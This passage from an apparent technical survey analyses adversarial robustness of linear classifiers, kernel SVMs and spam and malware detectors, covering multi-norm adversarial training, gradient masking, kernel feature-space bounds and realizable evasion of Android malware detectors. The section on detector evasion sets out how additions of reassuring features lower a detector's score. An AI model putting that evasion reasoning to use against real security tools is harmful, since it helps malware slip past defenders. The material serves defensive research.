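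The effect also appears in regression. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) considers s equally useful features, each with a true weight of 1. If the model uses the true weights, an attack of size r adds s²r² to the squared error when its size is measured in L∞, sr² in L2 and r² in L1. With 100 such features and r = 0.1, the added error is 100, 1 and 0.01.

Sparse weights are not always a weakness against attacks in other norms. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) links sparsity to L∞ robustness in two-class linear models but finds no apparent link to L2 robustness. This is consistent with the formulas, since the L2 penalty depends only on the Euclidean length of the weight vector, not on how the weights are distributed. In the 101-feature example, L2 robustness falls because training discards useful information.

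A defender can also train in one norm and tune the training budget against attacks in another. In one calculation, Vilucchio and colleagues choose the L2 training budget and amount of weight decay that minimise the error under L∞ attack. This can help when data are limited, but not in the 101-feature example with unlimited data, because L2 training doesn't change the direction of the weights there.

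### Attacks on a few heavy weights

Galloway and colleagues tested their logistic regression models of handwritten 3s and 7s with an attack that changes only a few pixels, turning white those with the most positive and most negative weights. Changing about 20 of the 784 pixels reduced the accuracy of the model trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 to chance. The undefended model was more robust to this attack, though FGSM had defeated it. The model with L2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks, and its accuracy declined gradually as they grew stronger.

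Turning 20 black pixels white is a change of 20 in L1 and about 4.5 in L2. Both are smaller than the changes made by the largest L∞ attack used in training, but each of the 20 pixels changes by four times the training budget ε. The trained model had most of its weight on a few pixels, so these changes were enough to cause misclassification. Training with a different ε changed the number of pixels needed.

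The comparison with the undefended model is less certain. Galloway and colleagues say they chose the pixels using the weights of the FGSM-trained model and of a model with strong L1 decay. If they used the same pixels against the undefended model, they may have overstated its robustness, because its heaviest weights could be on other pixels. An optimal L0 attack, which picks the most damaging pixels for each model and image, would give a fairer comparison, and it could only lower the figure of 20 for the FGSM-trained model.

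Spreading the weights evenly gives a linear classifier better protection against sparse attacks. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) trained linear SVMs with different weight penalties to detect spam and malicious PDF files. The attacker knew the weights and could change an increasing number of words in the emails or keywords in the PDFs. The SVM with an L∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly. The L∞ norm is the dual of the L1 norm used to measure the attack, and penalizing it spreads the weights evenly, so the attacker has to change many features.

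They measured evenness as ‖w‖₁/(n‖w‖∞), which equals 1 when all weights have the same magnitude and 1/n when only one is nonzero. This is also the ratio of the L1 budget to the L∞ budget, divided by n. In the 101-feature example, the ordinary classifier has an evenness of 0.11, and the one trained at 0.3 has 0.01.

Evenness did not always predict robustness. On the PDF files, one of the SVMs was more robust than the standard SVM although its weights were less even. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to a limit on the attacker, who could add keywords but not remove them. Such an attacker can exploit only the weights that make a file look more legitimate when keywords are added, but the evenness measure counts all the weights. Demontis and colleagues also rewarded evenness when tuning the SVMs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

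### Training against several norms

To protect against several norms at once, a defender has to assume that the attacker will choose the most damaging one. For a linear classifier, this means subtracting the largest of the separate penalties from every signed score:

max(ε∞‖w‖₁, ε₂‖w‖₂, ε₁‖w‖∞)

Here ε∞, ε₂ and ε₁ are the budgets in the three norms. The largest of several norms is also a norm, so the training problem remains convex. In the formulation of Ribeiro and colleagues, a variable t stands for the penalty, and each extra norm adds one constraint on t.

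In the 101-feature example, the best defence against both an L∞ attack of 0.3 and an L1 attack of 2 gives the strong feature about 17.6 times the weight of each weak one, compared with 10 times in the ordinary classifier. The two penalties are then equal, and robust accuracy is 84% under either attack. Clean accuracy is 99.7%. The ordinary classifier is 69% accurate under the worse of the two attacks, and the classifier trained only against the L∞ attack is 50% accurate. Separate classifiers could reach 95.5% against the L∞ attack and 97.7% against the L1 attack, so protecting against both with one classifier lowers robust accuracy by at least 12 percentage points but hardly lowers clean accuracy.

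Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe two ways to train against several types of attack. The "max" strategy trains on whichever attack produces the highest loss for each example. The "avg" strategy trains on every type of attack and averages the losses, so good results against one attack can offset bad results against another. For neural networks, each extra norm requires another attack on every training example, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of norms. For linear models, each extra norm only requires calculating another norm of the weights.

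Protection against L1 and L∞ attacks also gives a linear classifier some protection against L2 attacks. The argument is short:

1. If an input withstands both attacks, its signed score z is larger than ε∞‖w‖₁ and larger than ε₁‖w‖∞.
2. Multiplying these inequalities gives z² > ε₁ε∞‖w‖₁‖w‖∞.
3. Since ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞ is never smaller than ‖w‖₂², z is larger than √(ε₁ε∞)‖w‖₂, so the input also withstands any L2 attack up to √(ε₁ε∞).

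Croce and Hein derive the exact radius, which is slightly larger when ε₁/ε∞ is not a whole number. For a linear classifier on 784 pixels with budgets of 0.3 in L∞ and 10 in L1, their formula gives a guaranteed L2 radius of 1.74, compared with only 0.46 for an arbitrary classifier with the same two guarantees. The linear classifier's radius is larger because its boundary is flat. If two perturbations leave the input on the correct side, so does every perturbation on the line between them.

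For the same reason, mixing two norms doesn't help the attacker. Tramèr and Boneh consider an adversary who uses a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other and adds the two perturbations. The drop in a linear score is then at most a weighted average of the drops that the two attacks would cause separately at full budget, which cannot exceed the larger one. With the weights (2, −3, 6) from the earlier example, an L∞ attack of 0.1 lowers the score by 1.1, an L1 attack of 0.15 lowers it by 0.9, and an attack that uses half of each budget lowers it by 1.0.

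An attacker who can use both budgets in full is stronger. The penalties then add up to 2.0 in this example, and training against the larger one alone isn't enough. Demontis and colleagues tested an "octagonal" penalty, (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, which matches an attacker who makes an L∞ and an L1 perturbation together, with budgets proportional to 1 − ρ and ρ. They designed it as a compromise between sparse and even weights, and it gave reasonable security with far fewer nonzero weights than the L∞ penalty.

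Mixing can also help the attacker if one of the perturbations is a rotation or translation of an image. Tramèr and Boneh model these as moving the strong feature to one of N positions and measure the budget by N. They prove that combining such a move with L∞ noise is stronger than either attack alone, even against a linear classifier, if all the weights are positive and the strong feature has the largest weight. The most damaging move may be to a nearby position, which uses little of the budget, so the attacker can use the rest for noise.

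Their experiments with neural networks show the same difference. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against both L∞ and L1 attacks was 61.1% accurate when the attacker chose one of them for each image and 58.0% accurate when the attacker mixed them. For L∞ noise and rotations, mixing reduced the accuracy of a similarly trained network from 65.7% to 56.0%. The small drop in the first case would be expected if the network is nearly linear close to each image.

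Training in one norm gave these networks little protection against attacks in some others. The table shows the accuracy of convolutional networks on all ten MNIST digits under the strongest of several attacks in each norm. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

| Training | Clean | L∞, 0.3 | L1, 10 | L2, 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
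| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three ("max") | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Unlike the linear classifier in the 101-feature example, the L∞-trained network was about as robust to L1 and L2 attacks as the ordinarily trained one. Training against all three norms helped, but the resulting network was much less robust than the specialised ones. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* also reported lower robust accuracy when the attacks covered all three norms, in a 2026 experiment with a different architecture.

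Part of the shortfall on MNIST came from gradient masking, where a model's gradients stop guiding an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. The L∞-trained network seemed to have 78.1% accuracy under an L2 version of PGD, but an attack that used no gradients cut this to 14.0%. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so the gradient did not indicate which black pixels were worth changing by a larger amount. Networks trained against all three norms also learned to do this. Gradient masking can't happen in a linear classifier, because its weights determine the worst perturbation in every norm.

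### Perturbations that no classifier resists together

Sometimes no classifier can resist two types of attack at once. Tramèr and Boneh call two types of perturbation mutually exclusive if every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least that of guessing. They prove that L∞ and L1 perturbations are mutually exclusive for data like those of Tsipras and colleagues, in which each weak feature has a mean of size η. The proof assumes that the two classes are equally common, that the features are independent given the label, and that the attacker can change an input by up to 2η in L∞ norm or 2 in L1 norm.

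The earlier case has 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03, and a strong feature that is right 95% of the time. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can make a positive input's weak features look negative while leaving the strong feature alone. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse a negative input's strong feature while leaving the weak ones alone. The two attacks produce inputs with the same distribution, so the classifier cannot distinguish the classes they came from. Any gain in accuracy under one attack therefore brings an equal loss under the other, and the two accuracies add up to at most 100%.

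A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy under the L∞ attack and 0% under the L1 attack. One that sums the weak features has 0.1% accuracy under the L∞ attack and 99.9% under the L1 attack. Reversing the strong feature requires a change of 2 in any norm, whereas reversing all the weak ones requires a change of 600 in L1 but 0.06 in L∞. The norm therefore determines which features are hard to attack. The theorem extends to other pairs of dual norms, but not to L2, which is its own dual.

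Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ noise combined with rotations and translations, though the bound approaches 50% only as the number of positions grows. With 49 possible positions for the strong feature, separate classifiers can keep the error below 10% under each attack, but they estimate numerically that no single classifier can have an average error below about 42.5%.

An L1 budget of 2 is just enough to flip the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. With a budget of 1.9, the attacker can't turn a +1 into a −1, so a nonlinear classifier could use the strong feature when it is close to either value and rely on the weak features otherwise. It would be about 95% accurate under either attack. A linear classifier can't switch between features, and the best one is only about 50% accurate when the attacker can choose between the two attacks.

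For linear classifiers, the conflict covers a wider range of budgets. An attacker who mixes the two norms can move the strong feature and every weak feature's mean to zero whenever

η/ε∞ + 1/ε₁ ≤ 1

The altered inputs then contain no information about the label, so no classifier can beat guessing. Mixing the two norms gives an attacker no extra power against a linear classifier, so an attacker who has to choose one norm can also hold a linear classifier to 50% accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh give an example that satisfies this condition exactly, with at least 200 weak features, an L∞ budget of 1.5η and an L1 budget of 3. They construct a nonlinear classifier that keeps at least 65% accuracy against an attacker who has to choose one norm. It uses the strong feature's sign but not its magnitude, so an L1 attacker gains nothing by moving that feature farther once its sign has changed.

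## Kernel support vector machines

A kernel SVM can have a curved boundary, so it can withstand some combinations of attacks that defeat every linear classifier. But unlike with a linear classifier, there is no formula for the strongest perturbation, so an attacker has to search for it. A failed search may mean that the classifier is robust or only that the search was poor.

### A gradient that depends on the input

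With the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, the gradient of the score g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₂²) + b with respect to the input is

∇g(x) = 2γ Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ (xᵢ − x) exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₂²)

Each positive training point adds to the gradient a vector pointing towards itself, and each negative one adds a vector pointing away from itself. At distance r from a training point, its vector has length 2γαᵢ r e^(−γr²), which is greatest at r = 1/√(2γ) and then falls quickly. With γ = 0.5 and αᵢ = 1, the length is 0.61 at distance 1 and about 0.00002 at distance 5. At distance 15, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient is therefore almost zero at an input far from every training point, however close the boundary is.

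The gradient can also point the wrong way. Suppose there is one feature, with a positive training point at 0, a negative one at 4, equal weights αᵢ = 1 and no offset. The boundary is at 2 for any γ. An attacker with a budget of 3.5 could change the classification of a positive input at −1 by moving it to 2.5. With γ = 0.01, the distant negative point has more effect on the gradient, so a gradient attack moves right and succeeds. With γ = 0.1, the nearby positive point has more effect, so the attack lowers the score by moving left, away from both training points, and never reaches the boundary. The direction changes at γ ≈ 0.067.

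FGSM fails here, and so does PGD if it starts from the original input. PGD from a random point within the budget succeeds about 44% of the time, so several restarts would almost certainly find the error.

A single large step can also overshoot. With γ = 10 and an offset of 0.1, the classifier in this example predicts the negative class only within about 0.5 of the point at 4. FGSM with a budget of 2 moves an input from 2.9 to 4.9, past this region, while steps of 0.5 land inside it.

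### Perturbing the kernel features

For every kernel there is a map φ from inputs to feature vectors, often with infinitely many coordinates, such that k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). The score is linear in these features:

g(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢφ(xᵢ)

If an attacker could add any vector of length up to ρ to φ(x), the linear formula would apply again, and the signed score would fall by at most ρ‖w‖. But a real attacker can only change x, and most changes to φ(x) do not correspond to any input. With a Gaussian kernel, every φ(x) has length 1, so the feature vectors of inputs lie on a sphere, and the worst feature perturbation usually moves φ(x) off it.

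For the Gaussian kernel, changing an input by an L2 distance r moves its feature vector by

ρ(r) = √(2 − 2e^(−γr²))

A classifier that withstands every feature perturbation of this length therefore withstands every input perturbation up to r. Xu and colleagues proved a general version for kernels that are smooth enough, and concluded that robustness in feature space is the stronger requirement. They also gave an example of a non-smooth kernel, which equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. An SVM with this kernel can fit its training set perfectly but gives every new input the same label. A Gaussian kernel approaches this kernel as γ grows.

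In an appendix, Xu and colleagues claimed more: that the highest score an attacker can reach by changing the input by up to r equals the highest score from changing the features by up to ρ(r). Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013) refuted this in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*. Their counterexample takes w = φ(x) with a Gaussian kernel:

1. The score of the unaltered input is φ(x)·φ(x) = 1.
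2. The score of any other input x′ is k(x′, x), which is below 1, so no change to the input can raise the score.
3. Adding a vector of length ρ(r) in the direction of w raises the score to 1 + ρ(r).

With γ = 0.1 and r = 1, the two sides of the claimed equality are 1 and 1.44. The proof assumed that the feature vectors of real inputs come arbitrarily close to every point in feature space, which can't be true if those vectors all have length 1. Nothing else in the original paper depends on the theorem, and the inequality still holds, so feature-space training still gives a valid guarantee.

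That guarantee can be very pessimistic. In the two-point example with γ = 0.1 and r = 1, the feature bound allows every score to fall by 0.55, but the largest drop that can actually occur is 0.50 for an input at 1 and 0.18 for an input at −1.

The bound is useless for large budgets. With a Gaussian kernel, w·φ(x) can't exceed ‖w‖, so once ρ reaches 1 the attack can cancel the weights' entire contribution, and zero weights are optimal. ρ reaches 1 at an input budget of r = 0.83/√γ. With γ = 0.5, feature-space training gives zero weights once the input budget reaches 1.18, although a boundary at 2 protects both training points against any change smaller than 2.

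*Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* uses the feature-space bound with the hinge loss. To save computation, each update uses one training example and one random wave that helps approximate the kernel. The published derivation has a sign error. The worst perturbation adds ρ‖w‖ to the quantity inside the hinge loss, but the derivation and the update rule both subtract it. A program that followed the printed rule would train on the perturbation that most reduces the loss, so the reported gains in robustness are hard to interpret without checking the code.

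Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, apply the idea to regression. If f is the fitted function and ‖f‖ is the length of its weight vector in feature space, the worst squared error under a feature perturbation is

(|y − f(x)| + ρ‖f‖)²

They minimise the average of this by repeatedly solving a weighted form of kernel ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on ‖f‖². After each round, they recompute the weights and the penalty from the latest errors. A few rounds are usually enough, but the computation per round grows with the cube of the number of examples unless one uses an approximation.

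Ribeiro and colleagues point out that training against input perturbations is also convex in f. It is difficult because the inner search for the worst input can stop before finding it. Perturbing the features instead makes that search unnecessary.

The method is mainly a way to fit functions accurately without tuning. It sets ρ in proportion to 1/√n for n examples, without needing to know the noise level, and the results are often comparable to those of ridge regression tuned by cross-validation. But an attacker's budget doesn't shrink as the defender collects more data, so a defender would have to set ρ to match that budget.

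For the Gaussian kernel, their table of matching input budgets gives r² = (1/γ) log(2/(2 − ρ)), but the distance formula above gives r² = (1/γ) log(2/(2 − ρ²)). At ρ = 0.1, the table's budget r is about three times too large.

### Kernel width and failed attacks

*Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) measured how often gradient attacks on Gaussian SVMs succeed at different values of γ. The experiments used two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, and a collection of emails. An attack counted as successful if it changed the classification within 30 steps. The table shows the results for SVMs that distinguish 1s from 2s in MNIST.

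| γ | Clean accuracy | Attacks on 1s that succeed | Attacks on 2s that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 100% | 94.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% | 17.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 11.3% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 36.3% | 15.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Attacks on linear SVMs always succeeded. The success rate against Gaussian SVMs fell sharply over a narrow range of γ, with little loss of clean accuracy. Han and Rubinstein conclude that a carefully chosen narrower kernel can make an SVM much more robust to this attack.

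Each step of the attack changed the most affected pixel by at least 5 grey levels out of 255, and later steps were larger. Over 30 steps, a pixel could move by more than twice the whole range from black to white. An attacker with that much freedom can turn a 1 into a real 2, so a successful attack always existed, and the 1.5% success rate measures how badly the search did. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3, the success rate also fell sharply, from 99.5% at γ = 0.01 to 30.4% at γ = 0.1. Under this limit, the SVM may have been more robust at the larger γ, but the experiment can't separate that from a poor search.

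Han and Rubinstein themselves found evidence for doubt. An SVM for all ten digits computes a score for each class, and moving away from the training points lowers every score without changing their order. They therefore designed an attack that lowers the ratio of the highest score to the second highest. On the same MNIST SVMs with γ = 0.5, this raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%. The attack changed the images by about 18 in L1 distance on average, slightly less than it needed against linear SVMs. It also succeeded 100% of the time at other values of γ from 0.01 to 10. On USPS, success rose only from 38.2% to 71.2%, because lowering the ratio doesn't help when the second-highest score is negative, as it often was.

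The ratio works because it doesn't flatten out where the scores do. For two Gaussian functions centred on xᵢ and xⱼ, the logarithm of the ratio has the constant gradient 2γ(xᵢ − xⱼ), so the attack always moves in the direction from one centre to the other.

Han and Rubinstein note that their ratio is useless with two classes because the second score is the negative of the first. But an attacker who knows the training points in the SVM can split its score into the contributions of the positive and negative points and use the ratio of those. In the two-point example, attacking with this ratio moves the input at −1 to the right for every γ. Han and Rubinstein's two-class success rates are therefore weak evidence of how robust the SVMs are.

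They also proposed predicting an SVM's vulnerability before any attack by counting the support vectors that have a support vector of the opposite class within a distance of 2/√γ, where the kernel has fallen to 0.02. Attacks succeeded less often when the count was low. But the ratio attack succeeded against SVMs with very low counts, so a low count seems to predict that ordinary gradient descent will fail, not that the SVM is safe.

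### Kernel machines and neural networks

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far, covering five image datasets and three tabular ones. The image datasets are FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), QMNIST (digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The tabular datasets cover incomes, bank marketing and phishing websites.

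Yadav and colleagues trained kernel machines with three losses: the SVM's hinge loss, the squared loss (kernel ridge regression) and the logistic loss (kernel logistic regression). Most used a Gaussian kernel or a Laplacian one, which has a sharp peak at each training point. They also tested two variants:

- Random-feature classifiers approximate the kernel with a fixed number of random waves, which makes them cheap to run on large datasets.
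- Recursive feature machines repeatedly adjust the kernel so that it responds more to the directions in which the score changes most.

For comparison, they trained fully connected and convolutional neural networks, some of them adversarially. They chose each model's settings by its clean accuracy.

The experiments on images used PGD with 100 steps and a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and the reported accuracy is the lower of the two results. They also used SPSA, an attack that needs only the model's outputs, to check for gradient masking. The experiments on tabular data used an attack that produces only valid records.

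Kernel machines generally lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained networks as the perturbation budget grew. The gap in accuracy reached about 40 percentage points with ten classes and 70 with two. The most striking result was on KMNIST at an L∞ budget of 40/255 (about 0.16).

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel logistic regression | none | 73.4% |
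| Convolutional network (LeNet) | L∞, 16/255 | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network | L∞, 16/255 | 20.1% |
| Gaussian SVM | none | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel ridge regression | none | 12.5% |

The attack had two and a half times the budget that the networks had trained against, which puts them at a disadvantage in the comparison. The difference between the kernel machines is more surprising, because all three have the same form of score. However, kernel logistic regression had lower clean accuracy than almost every other model.

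The advantage shrank on harder images. On four of five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, kernel machines beat fully connected networks, by up to 4 points. The convolutional network was about as robust to L2 attacks as the kernel machines and more robust to L∞ attacks.

On SVHN, adapting the kernel improved clean accuracy at the expense of robustness:

| L∞ budget | Gaussian kernel | Gaussian recursive feature machine |
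|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 55/255 | 13.6% | 1.4% |

Much of the kernel's apparent advantage at larger budgets thus comes with a clean accuracy that few people would accept.

### Training against input perturbations

Yadav and colleagues also propose a way to train kernel machines adversarially without moving to feature space, where they consider the bound too conservative. Their QMNIST settings support this view. They trained against an L∞ budget of 24/255, which allows L2 changes of up to 2.6 on a 784-pixel image. With their kernel width (γ = 1/8), covering these changes requires a feature-space budget of 1.08, so feature-space training would return zero weights.

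For two classes, they approximate the exact problem in three steps:

1. They treat the score f as linear within the budget, so an L∞ attack can lower the signed score of xᵢ by about ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁.
2. They use the fact that the logistic loss never rises faster than the score falls, so the loss rises by at most this amount.
3. They add this amount to the ordinary loss, together with a penalty on the length of f in feature space.

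The resulting problem is

minimise over f: Σᵢ [log(1 + e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖²

This problem is convex because the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) is linear in f. The solution is a weighted sum of kernels and their derivatives at the training points. During training, the algorithm stores a perturbation for each example, moves it along the current gradient, clips it to the budget and then updates f. This alternation between attack and defence resembles ordinary adversarial training.

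For a linear classifier, ∇f equals w everywhere, so the new term is an L1 penalty outside the loss. The method therefore reduces to L1 weight decay rather than exact adversarial training.

For a curved classifier, the approximation can also underestimate the attack. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, each training point is near the peak of its own kernel function, where the gradient is almost zero. For example, if two training points of opposite classes are one unit apart, with γ = 10 and αᵢ = 1, the boundary is 0.5 from each and the gradient at each is 0.0009. At a budget of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.0005, but the attack raises the logistic loss by 0.38. Training could in principle lower the penalty by flattening the score at the training points without moving the boundary farther away.

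With more than two classes, the number of coefficients becomes a problem. The general solution has about 471 million coefficients for 60,000 images of 784 pixels each and ten classes. Yadav and colleagues prove that a restricted form with about 48 million is enough for the linearised problem, but the restriction makes the training problem non-convex, so their algorithm only approximates the solution. The theory also requires a smooth kernel, which excludes the Laplacian kernel.

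Adversarial training made Gaussian kernel logistic regression more robust on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST. The adversarially trained kernel model was the most robust of all the models, measured by the smallest successful perturbation of individual images. It also had the lowest clean accuracy on FashionMNIST, just below the same model without adversarial training. Training it took about 24 hours for ten classes, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 12 minutes for an adversarially trained convolutional network.

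### Testing for gradient masking

SPSA can reveal gradient masking because it estimates the slope of the loss without using the gradient. It adds a small random pattern to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original, and compares the model's loss on the two results. Averaging these comparisons over many patterns gives a direction in which to change the image. If SPSA finds more errors than a gradient attack, the gradients must have been misleading.

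Yadav and colleagues found that SPSA reduced the accuracy of Laplacian random-feature classifiers well below the level that gradient attacks had reached, including for one that had seemed robust even at very large budgets. Random-feature classifiers add up waves such as cos(ω·x + c), each with a random frequency vector ω. The gradient of a wave is proportional to ω, so a wave with a thousand times the frequency counts a thousand times as much in the gradient but no more in the score. The Laplacian kernel draws its frequencies from a heavy-tailed distribution, so some are enormous. The gradient then follows tiny ripples, which SPSA smooths over.

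The Gaussian kernel produces far fewer extreme frequencies than the Laplacian kernel. Gaussian random-feature classifiers kept higher accuracy under SPSA than under gradient attacks, and became more robust as the number of features increased. Yadav and colleagues found evidence of gradient masking only in the Laplacian random-feature classifiers.

This check can't detect the failures that Han and Rubinstein described. On a smooth score, SPSA estimates the same slope that a gradient attack computes. In the two-point example with γ = 0.1, both methods push the input at −1 to the left and miss the boundary. SPSA also fails if the loss is so flat that the two values it compares round to the same number. Yadav and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss for all their attacks, and this loss goes flat when a model is extremely confident.

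The first limitation they list is that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this is unlikely, because kernel machines should have smooth losses that suit gradient attacks. But Han and Rubinstein's Gaussian SVMs also had smooth scores, and switching to a different attack raised the success rate from 24% to 100%.

However, gradient attacks reduced the accuracy of the Gaussian SVM and ridge regression on KMNIST to 16.2% and 12.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so Gaussian kernels don't defeat these attacks in general. The 73.4% for logistic regression is therefore the figure that most needs checking. Logistic training may produce a better boundary, or the attack may fail on this model in particular. Yadav and colleagues tuned the kernel width separately for each loss and found that narrower kernels appeared more robust,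 so width may also explain part of the gap.

Three tests that need little compute would help show whether robust accuracy is below 73.4%: the ratio attack, an attack on the difference between two class scores from many random starting points, and a check of whether images altered to fool the Gaussian SVM also fool logistic regression. Until someone runs them, 73.4% is best treated as an upper limit.

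Yadav and colleagues name four other limitations. On images, they tested only norm-bounded attacks, not attacks that shift colours or distort shapes. They used only simple datasets on which kernel machines are competitive. They don't prove that kernel machines are more robust than networks, and they don't fully explain the masking in Laplacian random-feature classifiers.

### Why earlier studies found kernel SVMs fragile

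Yadav and colleagues say that Gaussian kernels are robust with proper tuning, and contrast their results with a 2021 thesis by T. T. Wang, which found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. Meyers and colleagues had also broken RBF SVMs with PGD, but needed about five times the budget that worked on linear SVMs.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as robust. Yadav and colleagues mostly compare kernel machines with ordinarily trained neural networks, which are very fragile, so a kernel SVM can be more robust than these networks and still misclassify most attacked images. A Gaussian SVM with only 16.2% accuracy under attack on KMNIST at 40/255 is fragile by any practical standard, which is consistent with the findings of the older studies.

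Kernel width also affects the results of attacks. A wide Gaussian kernel gives a nearly linear boundary and useful gradients, so attacks succeed easily. A narrow one can prevent the same attacks from finding the boundary. Two studies could therefore run the same attack on Gaussian SVMs with different kernel widths and reach opposite conclusions about robustness, without either measuring true robust accuracy.

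## Spam and malware detectors

A spam filter or malware detector works on a list of features, but an attacker has to change the message or file that the features describe. Norm budgets are a poor model of this task. Many features are binary, such as whether an app requests a certain permission, so a change of 0.1 corresponds to no real change in the app. Features also change together, since adding an object to a PDF file makes the file larger. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) adds that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, because malware can still work after an attacker adds many idle instructions, while one small deletion can disable it. Similarly, a spammer can add ordinary words freely but has to keep the link.

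A realizable attack changes the actual object and keeps it working. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, define it by four constraints:

1. The attacker has a practical way to make the change, which may mean additions only.
2. The altered object still does what the original did.
3. It looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
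4. The change survives any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

They prove that a realizable attack, meaning one that produces a working file, can succeed only if a successful attack on the features exists within the same limits. An attack on the features can succeed without being realizable, because there may be no working file with the features the attacker wants. A detector that withstands every feature change a realizable attack could cause is therefore safe from such attacks. If a detector trained on simulated feature changes fails against real files, either the simulation left out some possible changes or the detector never became robust to the ones it included.

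### The penalty when an attacker can only add

Suppose that malware has label +1, every feature is 0 or 1, and the attacker can only turn zeros into ones. Adding feature j changes the score by wⱼ, so the attacker gains only from features with negative weights, which the detector treats as signs of a legitimate file. With at most k additions, the worst perturbation adds the absent features with the most negative weights, and the score drops by

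D(x) = the sum of the k largest values of max(−wⱼ, 0) among the features absent from x

Exact adversarial training subtracts D(x) from the score of each malicious example and leaves legitimate examples unchanged, since the people who write them have no reason to evade the detector. The penalty depends on the input, but the training problem is still convex. It does not penalize positive weights, however large they are. For counts with no upper limit, the same argument gives a penalty of ε times the usual dual norm of the negative weights only.

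A detector might have weights of 2 and 1 on two suspicious features, weights of −0.8, −0.5 and −0.4 on three reassuring ones, and an offset of −0.5. A malicious file with only the two suspicious features scores 2.5. Adding the two most reassuring features lowers the score to 1.2, and adding all three lowers it to 0.8, so the score stays positive and no set of additions evades the detector. An ordinary L0 budget of two changes would also let the attacker delete both suspicious features, which would lower the score to −0.5. Training against that budget would penalise the detector's most useful weights to defend against an attack that might break the malware.

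If the attacker can add any number of features, negative weights cannot reduce the robust loss. If a feature has weight −0.8, for example, the strongest attack adds it to every malicious file that lacks it, so it contributes −0.8 to all their scores. Setting this weight to zero and lowering the offset by 0.8 leaves those scores unchanged. It also lowers the score of every legitimate file without the feature, which is an improvement, so the robust loss cannot rise.

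The result is a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when an attacker adds something. It cannot use any evidence that a file is legitimate, which can make it less accurate. Pierazzi and colleagues cite work on Windows malware in which monotone classifiers raised many false alarms and lowered the detection rate by 13% on average.

Real additions are less flexible than this model assumes. Code borrowed from a legitimate app usually brings several features with it, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, and some of them may make the file look more malicious. A detector can safely keep a negative weight on one feature if every available change that adds it also adds enough suspicious features to offset it. The strongest attack also becomes harder to find, because two changes may add some of the same features, so taking the best change at each step may no longer give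 the best combination.

### Evenly spread weights on Android

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tried to reduce the influence of each change an attacker makes. They worked with Drebin, a linear SVM that detects Android malware from binary features such as permissions and calls to system functions. Their version, Sec-SVM, puts an upper and a lower limit on every weight, which has much the same effect as an L∞ penalty.

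The Sec-SVM experiments used 121,329 legitimate and 5,615 malicious apps and kept 10,000 features. The results are averages over ten runs with 30,000 training apps each. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a classifier that averaged 50 SVMs detected more than 96% of the unaltered malware, and the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM detected slightly less. An attacker who knew the weights had to change two features to cut the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, and 15 to cut Sec-SVM's to the same level. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

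Demontis and colleagues chose Sec-SVM's limits by simulating this kind of attack, so the test favours the defence. Their search for good limits also produced smaller weights on signs of legitimacy than on signs of malware, much as the penalty for additions would. Changes not aimed at the detector did little harm. After a commercial program obfuscated the malware's code, every detector still caught at least 90% of it at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

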